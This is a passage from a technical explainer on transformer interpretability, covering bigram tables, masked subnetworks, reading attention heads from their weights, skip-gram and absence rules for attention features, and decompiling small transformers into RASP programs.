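| "at" after "pay", (5, 1) | (1.39, 0.28) | 2 | 0 | (2, 0) |
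| "at" as the whole text, (2, 4) | (0.63, 1.26) | 9.1 | 0 | (9.1, 0) |
| Raw embedding of "at", (4, 0) | (1.41, 0) | 0 | 1.41 | (0, 1.41) |

On both real texts, the MLP uses neuron 1 and pushes the prediction towards "least", but on the raw embedding it uses only neuron 2. The MLP's bigram table therefore gives "least", "once" and "home" logits of 1.41, 4.24 and 7.07, so "home" has a 94 per cent probability of following "at". Averaging these logits with the direct path's still ranks "home" first, with scores of 2.12, 2.83 and 3.54. The table correctly records what the MLP's weights do to the raw embedding, but the MLP never receives that embedding in either text.

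These weights are invented, but real streams also move away from the embeddings quickly. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, fitted linear maps from the stream at each layer back to the embeddings and forward to the final layer, and measured how far each map rotates a typical direction. In GPT-2 Large, the first layer alone raised the rotation back to the embeddings from 0 to 56 degrees and lowered the rotation to the final layer from 71 to 46 degrees. After one layer, the stream is therefore already closer to the final layer's prediction of the next token than to the current token's embedding.

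The weakness should therefore be worst for late MLPs, such as MLP 18 in Llama-2-7B. The ablations do not address it, because they remove MLPs that were reading their normal input rather than raw embeddings. The suffixes in the tables suggest that a raw embedding is often a usable substitute for the normal input, since an MLP given meaningless input would be unlikely to produce a list of words ending in "-ing". Feeding the MLP the average residual stream it receives for each token across many texts would show whether the same bigrams still rank highest, but this requires a corpus, which the method is meant to avoid.

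### How well the direct path predicts bigrams

The direct path has a related problem, because a model with dozens of blocks doesn't have to store bigrams there. Chang and Bergen correlated the surprisals from different parts of a model with those from bigrams counted in a corpus. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two surprisals always rise and fall together.

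| Model | Full model | Direct path | Embeddings with a fitted linear map | Selected subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.305 | 0.615 | 0.964 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.628 | 0.936 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 Small (retrained) | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.921 | 0.987 |

In all three models, the full network resembles a bigram model at least as closely as the direct path does, and in Pythia 160M it does so much more closely. This corrects the view that the direct path is a bigram table with other mechanisms added on top.

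GPT-2's direct path is also limited because the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Before normalisation, the path therefore gives "at" after "least" the same score as "least" after "at". Llama-2-7B avoids this problem because it has separate matrices. The correlations show that one should not assume the direct path contains most of a model's bigram information. They do not show that the tables from OLMo and Llama are wrong, because an in-model table does not have to match a corpus.

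The linear map greatly improves the match in all three models, so the embeddings contain much of the necessary information in a form that the unembedding cannot decode directly. Tuned lens results call for caution because the tuned lens fits the same kind of map, which, as Chang and Bergen point out, can produce bigram predictions that the model itself has not computed.

### Finding a bigram subnetwork with a mask

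The last column of the table comes from Chang and Bergen's main method, which chooses the weights instead of the path. They look for a small set of weights that predicts bigrams when all the others are zero, leaving the embeddings, unembeddings and normalisation intact. The method works as follows:

1. Give every weight a mask value between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5, and multiply the weight by it. The model's own weights stay frozen.
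2. Train the mask values to minimise the cross-entropy between the masked model's predictions and the corpus bigram probabilities, plus λ times the average mask value. The second term penalises keeping weights.
3. Make the masks gradually sharper, so that they move towards 0 or 1.

The mask sharpens during training because each mask value is the sigmoid of m/T, where m is the trained number and the temperature T shrinks by a factor of 1.001 at each step. An m of 0.05 gives a mask value of 0.51 at the start and 0.999 after 5,000 steps. With λ = 100, the penalty is 50 for keeping half the weights and 0.17 for keeping 0.17 per cent of them. Training a mask takes 4 to 12 hours on one graphics card.

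In every model they tested, up to about a billion parameters, the best subnetwork reached a correlation above 0.95 with the corpus bigrams. The correlation stopped improving at around 10 million weights, whatever the model's size. In Pythia 1B, 1.4 million of the 805 million available weights, or 0.17 per cent, were enough for a correlation of 0.959. The first MLP contained more of the selected weights than any other block. By the end of Pythia 1B's training, 82 per cent of the selected weights were in MLPs and the rest were in attention blocks.

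The concentration in the first MLP supports adding MLP paths to the direct path, as Chen and colleagues do. It also suggests trusting the first MLP's table more than those of later MLPs, because its normal input is closest to a raw embedding.

However, training a mask can find things the model did not learn. Chang and Bergen also applied it to a version of Pythia 1B that kept the trained embeddings and unembeddings but had random weights in every block. The resulting subnetwork had a correlation of 0.986, almost the same as the 0.987 for the fully trained model. A high correlation is therefore not enough to conclude that the blocks had learned bigrams. Neither search had a penalty for keeping weights, so these results do not show that a random model contains an equally small subnetwork.

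The stronger evidence is that removing the subnetwork sharply raised the model's loss and reduced its text to a single frequent token repeated over and over. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights, spread over the blocks in the same way, had almost no effect. Chang and Bergen also trained a second mask to preserve the model's own predictions instead of bigram predictions. In Pythia 1B, this mask kept only 0.93 per cent of all the weights but 38 per cent of the bigram subnetwork, an overlap 15 times larger than chance.

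The selected weights therefore matter to the full model, but not necessarily because they store bigrams, since a model that can only repeat one token has lost much more than its bigrams. Chang and Bergen do not claim that the full model makes hidden bigram predictions, and they note that other sets of weights might work as well. Their method shares a weakness with the jet tables, because setting more than 99 per cent of the weights to zero gives the remaining ones inputs that they never receive in the full model. The method also cannot reveal bigrams that a model has learned but the corpus lacks, because the corpus bigrams are the training target.

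### Reading what a head does from its weights

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) uses a simpler table for attention heads, the expanded output-value matrix M from the section on paths. Each row of M stands for a token that the head attends to. M leaves out the current token B, so it needs one entry per pair of tokens rather than one per triple. For a 32,000-token vocabulary, this reduces a head's table from 131 TB to 4.1 GB.

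Their method, MAPS, starts from a list of known relations instead of trying to interpret the top entries. For the relation between countries and capitals, it checks each country's row and counts how often the capital is among the k highest entries:

φ_R(M) = (number of pairs whose target is in the top k) / (number of pairs).

For most relations, k is 10, or 25 for the Llama 3.1 models, which have larger vocabularies. If 30 of 100 capitals are in the top k, the score is 0.3. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if its score is at least 0.15, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads. They scored heads for 20 relations in six models.

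Like the jet tables, this table uses raw embeddings as inputs. Elhelo and Geva tested whether this matters by running the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England", projecting each head's real output onto the vocabulary, and computing the same score from it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two scores across heads was 0.85 for countries and capitals, 0.95 for copying names, and above 0.7 for most relations. It was lowest for the last letter of a word, at 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could also attend to the rest of the prompt.

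For many heads, raw embeddings are therefore a reasonable substitute for the actual input. This substitution cannot simply be extended to MLPs. Once the attention proportions are fixed, a head's output is a linear function of its input, so a small input error causes a small output error, whereas in an MLP it can switch a neuron on or off.

Elhelo and Geva also removed heads, but many at a time. In Pythia 12B, which has 1,440 heads, they removed up to 150 of the heads that scored highest for a relation and measured accuracy on prompts that require that relation. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of randomly chosen heads.

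| Relation | All heads present | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Copying names | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Removing the heads for capitals barely changed accuracy on other relations, which went from 0.89 to 0.90. Removing the heads for comparatives lowered accuracy on other relations from 0.92 to 0.63. The drops were often smaller in the Llama 3.1 models.

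These results make overdetermination a more convincing explanation for the tiny effects in OLMo. If many heads share a relation, removing one changes little, even though removing all of them destroys the relation. Elhelo and Geva found that a relation is usually spread over many heads to varying degrees. In GPT-2 Small, they used MAPS to identify the heads that earlier work had described as copying names or suppressing copies, along with 25 others that do similar things.

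The choice of layer may also have contributed to the small effects, since Chen and colleagues' four heads were all in the first block. Elhelo and Geva used GPT-4o to look for patterns in the tokens that each head transforms most strongly. It found patterns for 60 to 96 per cent of heads in the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, but for only 20 to 60 per cent in the early and last layers. Early heads may mainly write information for later blocks to use rather than promote words directly.

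One possible fix is to pass the embeddings through the first MLP before computing a head's table. This gives later heads an input closer to the one they normally receive and still needs no corpus. Elhelo and Geva credit this variation to *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023), which used vocabulary tables to study heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or a number into the next one.

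MAPS leaves out the query-key matrix, so it shows what a head does with a token but not when the head attends to it. It also covers only relations between single tokens, which excludes idioms. A table that captures "for … purposes" needs the current token, so it still requires the larger trigram calculation.

### Neurons that detect n-grams

The idea that MLPs store n-gram-like entries is older than all these methods. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes an MLP as a list of keys and values, which are its neurons' input weights and output vectors. It conjectures that each key matches a pattern in the text, and that the corresponding value represents the distribution of tokens that usually follow that pattern. If the pattern is a single token, the pair is one row of a bigram table. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*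 (2025) compares the neurons with features learned by sparse autoencoders and finds the neurons nearly as interpretable.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for such rows in the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either on or exactly zero. They ran over 5 million tokens of text through the models and searched the first half of each network for token detectors. They counted a neuron as a token detector if it switched on at least 95 per cent of the time when one of at most five tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95 per cent of its activations.

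The largest model had 5,351 token detectors. One neuron in layer 5 responds to "weather" in its various spellings and promotes "patterns" and "conditions". Voita and colleagues also found neurons that detect sequences of two or three tokens. Different layers mostly cover different tokens: in the largest model, no layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover more than 10,000. A table from any single MLP would therefore contain useful rows for only a small part of the vocabulary, which is a good reason to combine several paths.

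Voita and colleagues recorded the neurons on real text, so their detectors do not depend on artificial inputs. Their results also give a more specific reason to distrust raw embeddings as inputs to late MLPs. More than 80 per cent of the detectors in the largest model suppress the tokens that activate them; the "weather" neuron, for example, also suppresses "weather". The early layers therefore remove some information about the current token while preparing to predict the next one. A raw embedding still contains that information and lacks what the early layers would have replaced it with.

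Some neurons do not fit into a table of tokens. Voita and colleagues found neurons that respond to a token's position in the text, regardless of what the token is. In the smallest OPT model, ten neurons in the second layer respond to different positions and together cover all the possible ones. A bigram table attributes such a neuron's output to the token in the row, even though the output does not depend on that token.

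## Extracting rules for when an attention feature switches on

A trigram table for one attention head has about 33 trillion entries, many of them redundant. If a head makes "English" more likely at "speak" when "Toronto" came earlier, it probably does the same for "Vancouver" or "Calgary", and at "speaks" or "talk". One rule over features, "a Canadian city, then a word for speaking", could replace all these entries. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues extract such rules from GPT-2 Small. They also account for how tokens compete for a head's attention, which a list of skip-trigrams does not show.

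### From a head to pairs of features

The method uses two sets of sparse autoencoder features. Input features describe the vectors that a head reads, and output features describe what it writes. Our example is an output feature that makes the model more likely to produce "English".

At position t, the head's output is y_t = Σ_i a_ti W_V x_i, where x_i is the vector at position i and a_ti is the proportion of attention that i receives. Friedman and colleagues rewrite this in three steps:

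1. Replace each x_i with a sum of input features, Σ_k f_k(x_i) d_k, where d_k is the direction of feature k and f_k(x_i) is its activation at position i.
2. Project the head's output onto the output feature's direction, u, and set negative results to zero (the function σ):

   activation = σ( Σ_i a_ti Σ_k f_k(x_i) · value(k) ), with value(k) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u.

3. Make the same replacement in the attention scores, which softmax turns into the proportions a_ti:

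   score(t, i) = Σ_q Σ_k f_q(x_t) f_k(x_i) · attn(q, k), with attn(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k.

The value score, value(k), measures how much input feature k raises the output feature when the head attends to it. The attention score, attn(q, k), measures how strongly feature q at the current token (the query feature) draws attention to feature k at an earlier token (the key feature). Both scores depend only on the weights and the feature directions, so computing them requires no text. The text only determines which features are active. The equations leave out the autoencoder's reconstruction error and the layer normalisation before the attention block.

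### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

The two scores combine into three types of rule.

- **Skip-gram rule:** the pair has a high attention score and the key feature has a high value score. "[Canadian city] … speaks" promotes "English".
- **Absence rule:** the attention score is high but the value score is low or negative. "[Montreal] … speaks" suppresses "English".
- **Counting rule:** a text contains both patterns, and the result depends on how often each occurs.

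To see how softmax produces all three, suppose that at "speak" a head gives a score of 1.1 to each Canadian city except Montreal, 2.2 to each "Montreal", and 0 to the first token of the text. We ignore all other tokens. Exponentiating the scores gives weights of about 3, 9 and 1. Let the contributions to the "English" feature be 4 for the other cities, −2 for Montreal and 0 for the first token. With n mentions of other cities and m of Montreal, the feature's input is

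(12n − 18m) / (3n + 9m + 1).

| Other cities (n) | Montreal (m) | Attention to other cities | Attention to Montreal | Feature's input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.69 | −0.46 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

The denominator is always positive, so the feature is on exactly when 12n is greater than 18m, which means that mentions of other cities outnumber mentions of Montreal by more than three to two. After one mention of another city, a mention of Montreal switches the feature off, and a second mention of another city switches it back on.

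Montreal, the distractor, takes attention away from the other city, which alone would lower the activation from 3 to 0.92. Its own contribution is negative, which switches the feature off. A distractor that contributed nothing could weaken the feature but never switch it off, unless the autoencoder also sets activations below a threshold to zero.

This matters for a first-layer output feature in GPT-2 Small that switches on at the end of web addresses, following the rule "[://] … [com]", but not if the address contains "twitter". The value scores are 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter", and the attention scores from "com" are 0.079 for "://" and 0.097 for "twitter". If the two key features are equally active, "twitter" would need 17 times as much attention as "://" to cancel that token's contribution. So "twitter" probably suppresses the feature mainly by drawing attention away from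 "://", with a threshold or other tokens accounting for the rest of the effect.

A head can also count occurrences of a single word by putting spare attention on the first token. If the first token's weight were 20 instead of 1, one, two and three mentions of Canadian cities would give inputs of 0.52, 0.92 and 1.24. With a threshold of 1, the feature would switch on at the third mention. Friedman and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 Small's first layer that tends to be stronger when "games" appears several times. They present only a few such cases, so it is unclear how common counting rules are.

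### Finding the rules

The input autoencoder has 24,576 features, so each head has about 604 million pairs of query and key features. Most pairs probably matter little. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits attention scores in a similar way, using features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It describes the interactions as quite sparse, and in one example text a single pair was much stronger than any other.

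Friedman and colleagues narrow down the pairs for each output feature as follows:

1. Keep the 100 key features with the highest value scores.
2. For each of them, keep the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. This leaves 10,000 pairs.
3. Rank the pairs by weight or by gradient, and keep as many as the description should contain.
4. Join the remaining pairs with "or", so that the output feature should be on if any of the rules matches.

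The weight-based ranking multiplies a key's value score by its attention score with a query. For one feature in the first layer, the key "If" has a value score of 0.139, and its attention scores are 0.132 with "then" and 0.088 with "you". The products are 0.018 and 0.012, so "[If] … [then]" ranks above "[If] … [you]". The "[If] … [then]" rule alone explains most of the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Describing a feature about vehicles takes a longer list of rules, with keys such as "vehicle" and "truck" and queries such as "sober" and "cruise".

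The gradient-based ranking needs a small set of texts. It multiplies each pair's attention score by a mask value of 1 and measures how much the output feature would change if the mask value changed slightly. If a pair has high scores but its features never occur together, its gradient is zero, while the weight-based ranking would still put it near the top.

Step 1 assumes that features with high value scores also attract attention, which is not always true. A head might attend to the previous token because of its position, but switch on its output feature because that token is an adjective. The rule would then need two key features at the same token, one for position and one for meaning. A single pair can also be misleading if another pair at the same two tokens cancels it. For example, "then" might attend to "If" only when "If" is nearby.

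### The test on GPT-2 Small

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of each of the model's 144 heads, using 2 billion tokens of web text. They then sampled 100 features per head and collected their activations on 50,000 sequences. For each feature, the positive examples were the texts with the highest activations, and the negative examples were random texts in which the feature was off. The paper's main text and appendix give different totals, but with either total the final test set has about 50 positive and 50 negative examples.

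The rules had to predict whether the feature was on. Recall (R) is the share of positive examples that a rule matches, and precision (P) is the share of matches that are correct. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). If the rules match 45 of 50 positive examples and 15 of 50 negative ones, recall is 0.9, precision is 0.75 and F1 is 0.82.

They conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the features well. Ranking the rules by gradient reached higher recall with fewer rules than ranking them by weight, but had lower precision. Features in higher layers needed more rules and still scored lower.

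The average F1 for each layer is roughly between 0.1 and 0.8, depending on the number of rules. For comparison, a description that always predicts "on" has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. A layer with a lower average can still have useful rules, especially if precision is high, but "described well" overstates the results for many of the higher layers. The test also doesn't measure how strongly a feature is on.

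A person can read a hundred rules for one feature. At that rate, describing all 2,048 features of a single head would take about 200,000 rules, and describing all heads would take about 29 million. That is far fewer than the entries in a trigram table, but still too many for anyone to read.

### How common are absence rules?

Friedman and colleagues looked for absence rules by taking the strongest pair for each output feature and searching for a distractor, which is a key feature that gets a higher attention score from the same query feature but has a negative value score. In the abstract, they report absence rules in over a quarter of features as early as the first layer, and in the introduction, they report distractors for over a third of skip-gram features. In the results section, they report distractors for a majority of features, apparently counting all layers, and the share grows with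 depth.

All these figures are weak evidence that the features behave this way, because the search has thousands of candidates. If three key features outrank the original one, and each is equally likely to have a positive or negative value score, the chance that at least one is negative is 87.5 per cent. The distractor might also never occur in the same text as the pattern. But the search also misses key features that take attention away and have a value score of zero or slightly above.

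*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) studies this competition directly. It applies softmax to one query feature's scores for every key feature in the dictionary, so that all the key features share a fixed total of attention. This identifies query features that attend to one specific thing, but it includes competition between key features that may never appear together. In an actual text, a key competes only with the keys of the other tokens present.

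Friedman and colleagues' texts provide better evidence. Among those that matched a skip-gram pattern, between 5 and 25 per cent also contained the distractor, and the feature's activation was lower on average in these texts. For first-layer features, they also put up to four copies of the distractor in front of texts that activated the feature, and the activation fell further with each copy. They don't report a comparison with neutral words, which would also take some attention, so part of the fall may not be specific to the distractor.

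### Why examples do not reveal what is missing

Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. For the web address feature, they would see a list of addresses and label it "end of a URL". None of the examples would contain "twitter", but most other words would be missing too, so readers would have no reason to ask about that one.

The effect of a distractor is hard to notice even for someone looking for it. If 5 per cent of matching texts normally contain a distractor, a random sample of 20 has a 36 per cent chance of containing none, even if the distractor has no effect. Showing the effect requires texts that match the pattern but fail to activate the feature, and a list of top activations excludes them.

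*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren et al., 2026) replaces vague natural-language labels with a more precise, structured language of patterns, but a pattern based only on activating texts would still leave out "twitter". The weights do contain this information, because "twitter" has its own attention and value scores whether or not a text includes it.

The test on GPT-2 Small has the same weakness. Its positive examples are the strongest activations, where distractors are least likely, and its random negative examples rarely contain the skip-gram pattern. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this favours recall over precision. A rule that left out "twitter" would therefore score almost as well as one that included it, even if it were wrong for every Twitter address.

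### Beyond the first layer

The rules are easiest to read in the first layer, where each input vector is a token's embedding plus its position. In later layers, earlier blocks produce the input features. In a model with only attention blocks, one could replace each of these features with its own rules, which produces longer patterns such as "[a] … [b] … [c], then d". But if a second-layer feature has 100 rules, and the key feature and query feature in each rule have 100 rules each, there are 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, combinations.

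MLP blocks prevent even that, because attention rules do not describe what an MLP does to the features. Friedman and colleagues note that one can ignore the MLPs, but the description will then be incomplete.

Token-level rules can badly misrepresent what a head responds to. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that, in a text about a trip to Zambia, gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The rule "[a] … [Ivory]" would be meaningless, because the head was responding to Zambia features that an earlier head had copied to "a" from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27.

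The features themselves may also be the wrong units. Many heads match two tokens: for example, they attend to the earlier token that refers to the same object as the current one. Feature pairs need a separate rule for every object. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, describe such matches without an autoencoder. They used prompts that place nine objects in labelled boxes and then ask which box contains one of them. Their method works as follows:

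1. Average the products of query and key vectors (the matrices q kᵀ) over pairs in which the key belongs to the right box.
2. Subtract the same average for pairs with a wrong box. What remains is the part of the interaction that depends on the match.
3. Use a singular value decomposition to find the few directions in which this difference is large.

In Llama 3.1 8B, matching by box order usually took two or three directions, and matching by object identity took nine or ten. Swapping both parts between the keys of two boxes moved most of the attention from one box to the other. Because the scores are linear in the query, Lee and colleagues could calculate how much of each score the two parts did not explain. Their method finds only matches that a researcher already knows to look for, whereas Friedman and colleagues' search starts from the weights.

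### Explaining attention in one text

Researchers at Anthropic developed a similar decomposition around the same time to fill a gap in their attribution graphs. These diagrams show which features influenced which others in one run of a model, but they treat the attention proportions as given. For a text in which "Aunt Sally" appears and "Aunt" later recurs, the graph showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended there.

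In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) break the attention score between two chosen positions into contributions from feature pairs, plus bias and error terms, and rank them by size. They also calculate how much each head contributes to every connection in the graph, to find which heads to examine. In the "Aunt Sally" text, the relevant heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from those heads' keys made the model predict generic aunt names instead.

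Their most surprising example is a yes-or-no question about whether bananas are yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of bananas and compare it with the one stated. Boosting a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". This is stronger causal evidence than adding distractor tokens provides, because it changes specific features in specific heads, but it covers only a few prompts.

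The examples also support Friedman and colleagues' worry about rules with one feature per token. When the text contained "Aunt Mary Sue" and later reached "Aunt Mary", two pairs of features drew attention to "Sue". One pair matched "Mary" with "the token after Mary", and the other matched names of aunts and uncles.

Both methods still handle competition between tokens poorly. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores at every position, but someone has to look through them to find which tokens took attention away from which others. Friedman and colleagues search for distractors automatically, but in a much smaller model and with rules that ignore most of the interactions.

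Explanations of individual texts may not give a general rule either. In Luger and colleagues' study, one head links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, which the tokeniser splits into "1" and "776". The feature pairs suggested a simple rule covering 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The explanations of individual texts had not revealed this limit.

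They also found a head whose queries push attention away. The test sentences listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. Of the five cities, the country's name attended most to the foreign one in 98 per cent of 185 cases. The queries for a country pointed away from the keys for its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities elsewhere. A search that keeps only the highest attention scores, like Friedman and colleagues', would miss the negative scores that produce this behaviour.

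### Describing all the attention at once

One way to include the competition is to describe how a head divides its attention over the whole text. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 summaries of a head's attention patterns and asked it to write Python programs that reproduce the patterns from the text alone. To measure the overlap between a program's output and the head's attention, they compared the two proportions for each token, then divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives two tokens proportions of 0.75 and 0.25 and the program gives them 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6.

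With the best program for each head, the average overlap on simple children's stories was 69 per cent for GPT-2 Small and 79 per cent for a Llama model with three billion parameters. Replacing a quarter of the heads' attention patterns with programs raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by as little as 16 per cent on average.

These results partly reflect heads that do very little. Many GPT-2 heads attend mainly to the first token, a pattern that is easy to program. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, replacing the best-fitting heads with programs worked no better than removing them until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Beyond that point, and at every level tested in the other two models, replacement worked better than removal. The programs only describe where a head attends, and the model's own weights still determine what information moves.

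Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, replace both parts and the MLPs with logical rules that use negation and counts. They do this for text classifiers and compare two ways of selecting the tokens a head attends to. One compares scores across the whole text and keeps every token whose score is close to the highest. The other uses a learned rule that judges each pair of tokens separately.

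| Classifying emotions in tweets | DistilGPT2 | BERT (6 blocks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| Rules, comparing scores across the text | 67.7% | 71.1% |
| Rules, judging each pair separately | 56.4% | 61.8% |
| Bag of words (adds up a weight for each word piece) | 64.0% | 63.8% |

Judging each pair separately lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points, making the rules less accurate than adding up word weights. Li and colleagues also fit the two versions differently, so competition may not explain the whole gap.

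## Recovering a whole program from a small transformer

Researchers can sometimes write the entire computation of a small, single-task transformer as a short program. Unlike rules for individual features, such a program describes how the network's parts combine to produce an answer. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs of this kind from ordinary transformers they had trained to copy, sort, count and check brackets.

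### A programming language for transformers

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. Its operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Attention performs "select", which determines which positions each position reads from, and "aggregate", which collects the information found there. MLPs perform the per-position operations, which transform the result at each position separately.

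The tool Tracr could already translate RASP programs into transformer weights. Recovering a program from trained weights would help test the conjecture that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. Training may produce the short program, which would explain the generalisation, but checking this requires finding the program in a trained network.

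Huang and colleagues use a dialect called D-RASP, for "Decompiled RASP". Every program starts with two variables. At each position, `token` is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which token stands there, and `pos` marks the position in the same way. Four operations create everything else:

- **select** gives each pair of positions a score, α(i, s) = v_q(i)ᵀ A v_k(s), where v_q and v_k are existing variables and A is a matrix.
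- **aggregate** turns the scores into proportions with softmax and averages a variable over the current and earlier positions in those proportions.
- **element_wise_op** applies some function at each position.
- **project** multiplies a variable by a matrix to get logits. The program adds the logits from all its project lines to make its prediction.

Older dialects of RASP don't use softmax. Including it lets D-RASP reproduce attention exactly.

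### Translating the network

The first step is to rewrite the whole network as a D-RASP program, which keeps the contributions to the residual stream in separate variables instead of adding them together. A first-layer head needs four select lines because its query and key can each depend on the token or the position. The matrix for the token–token line is the expanded query-key table from the section on paths. Two aggregate lines then collect tokens and positions. Their results have one entry per token or position, so a person can read them.

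An MLP becomes a single per-position operation that takes all the existing variables as inputs. Chen and colleagues needed jets to divide a nonlinear block's output among its inputs. Huang and colleagues avoid this division by treating the output as a new variable, but that variable is an unlabelled vector in the network's own space.

A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program: four select lines, two aggregate, one per-position operation, five project and a final softmax. Programs for larger networks quickly become unmanageable. If each MLP has a separate operation for every input, as in the later simplification, a layer with H heads multiplies the number of variables by 2(H + 1). With four heads, the 2 initial variables become 20, 200, 2,000 and then 20,000 over four layers. Each head also needs a select line for every pair of variables, so the last layer alone needs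 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, select lines. The full program has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer model with four heads.

The translation is exact only if layer normalisation divides by a fixed number, as in Baroni and colleagues' retrained GPT-2 models. Huang and colleagues instead fit the fixed divisors during the next step and check whether the outputs still match.

### Shortening the program

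The second step looks for a much smaller program that behaves like the network:

1. **Prune.** Each connection between two components gets a trainable gate. Closing the gate replaces the signal with a learned constant. Training minimises the difference between the pruned and original models' output distributions, plus λ times the expected number of open gates. A larger λ gives a shorter program that usually matches less well.
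2. **Split the MLPs.** A sum of new MLPs, each reading one variable, replaces an MLP that reads several.
3. **Substitute.** Simple operations from a library replace learned matrices and functions where the outputs still match. The library includes "same token", "previous position" and "keep only the largest entry".

Pruning starts with connections between whole components, expands the surviving ones into paths, and ends with individual pairs of query and key variables, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines. Each gate applies at every position in the text, so the result works for inputs of any length the model accepts. Many circuit-finding methods instead produce a diagram for one prompt template with fixed positions.

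An MLP cannot always be split, as the squaring block showed. Splitting worked for most of these models after pruning, and 88 per cent of the MLP operations in the final programs read a single variable. However, the new MLPs are refitted functions, so the program is no longer just a rearrangement of the original weights.

The substitution step was less successful. Library operations replaced 34 per cent of the select operations, 30 per cent of the project operations and 19 per cent of the MLP operations. The other operations still contain learned matrices or functions, which a person has to interpret from heat maps or sample inputs and outputs, so even a short program can take some work to understand.

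### Finding the most frequent letter

Both the 56-line and the 16-million-line program came from models trained to name the most frequent letter in a string. Pruning reduced each to three lines:

```
1. a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
3. prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Suppose the input is "b a b c b", with a start marker before it and a separator after it. At the separator, the program runs as follows:

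1. There are no select scores, so all seven tokens get equal attention. Averaging their lists of zeros and ones gives 3/7 for "b" and 1/7 for each of the others. The variable `a1` is therefore a histogram of the text.
2. The matrix passes each letter's share directly to that letter's logit and ignores the two markers. It also multiplies the shares by 10,000, which gives "b" a logit of about 4,286 and "a" and "c" about 1,429 each.
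3. Softmax gives "b" almost all of the probability.

As Bakalova (2026) explains in a blog post with the same title as the paper, the token with the highest value in `a1` is the majority token, so no further calculation is needed. The large multiplier matters for long inputs, because a lead of one occurrence in 150 tokens is a difference of only 0.007 in the histogram but 67 in the logits.

A program for checking nested brackets uses the same histogram less directly. It must allow another opening bracket only while fewer than four are open, but averaging gives proportions instead of counts. The start marker solves this because it occurs exactly once. The program allows another opening bracket only if the proportion of opening brackets minus the proportion of closing brackets is less than four times the marker's proportion, a comparison that doesn't depend on the text's length. For example,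 after the marker and four opening brackets, the marker's proportion is 0.2 and the opening brackets' is 0.8. Both sides of the comparison equal 0.8, so the program doesn't allow a fifth.

### Copying a list

The program for copying a list of distinct numbers uses two attention steps. Suppose the input list is 7, 3, 9 and the model has already copied 7 and 3. The program now has to find the number that follows 3 in the input.

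| Line | What it does | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. select | At each position, picks the position just before | From 9, picks the first 3 |
| 2. aggregate | Stores the token found there | 9 has the label "preceded by 3" |
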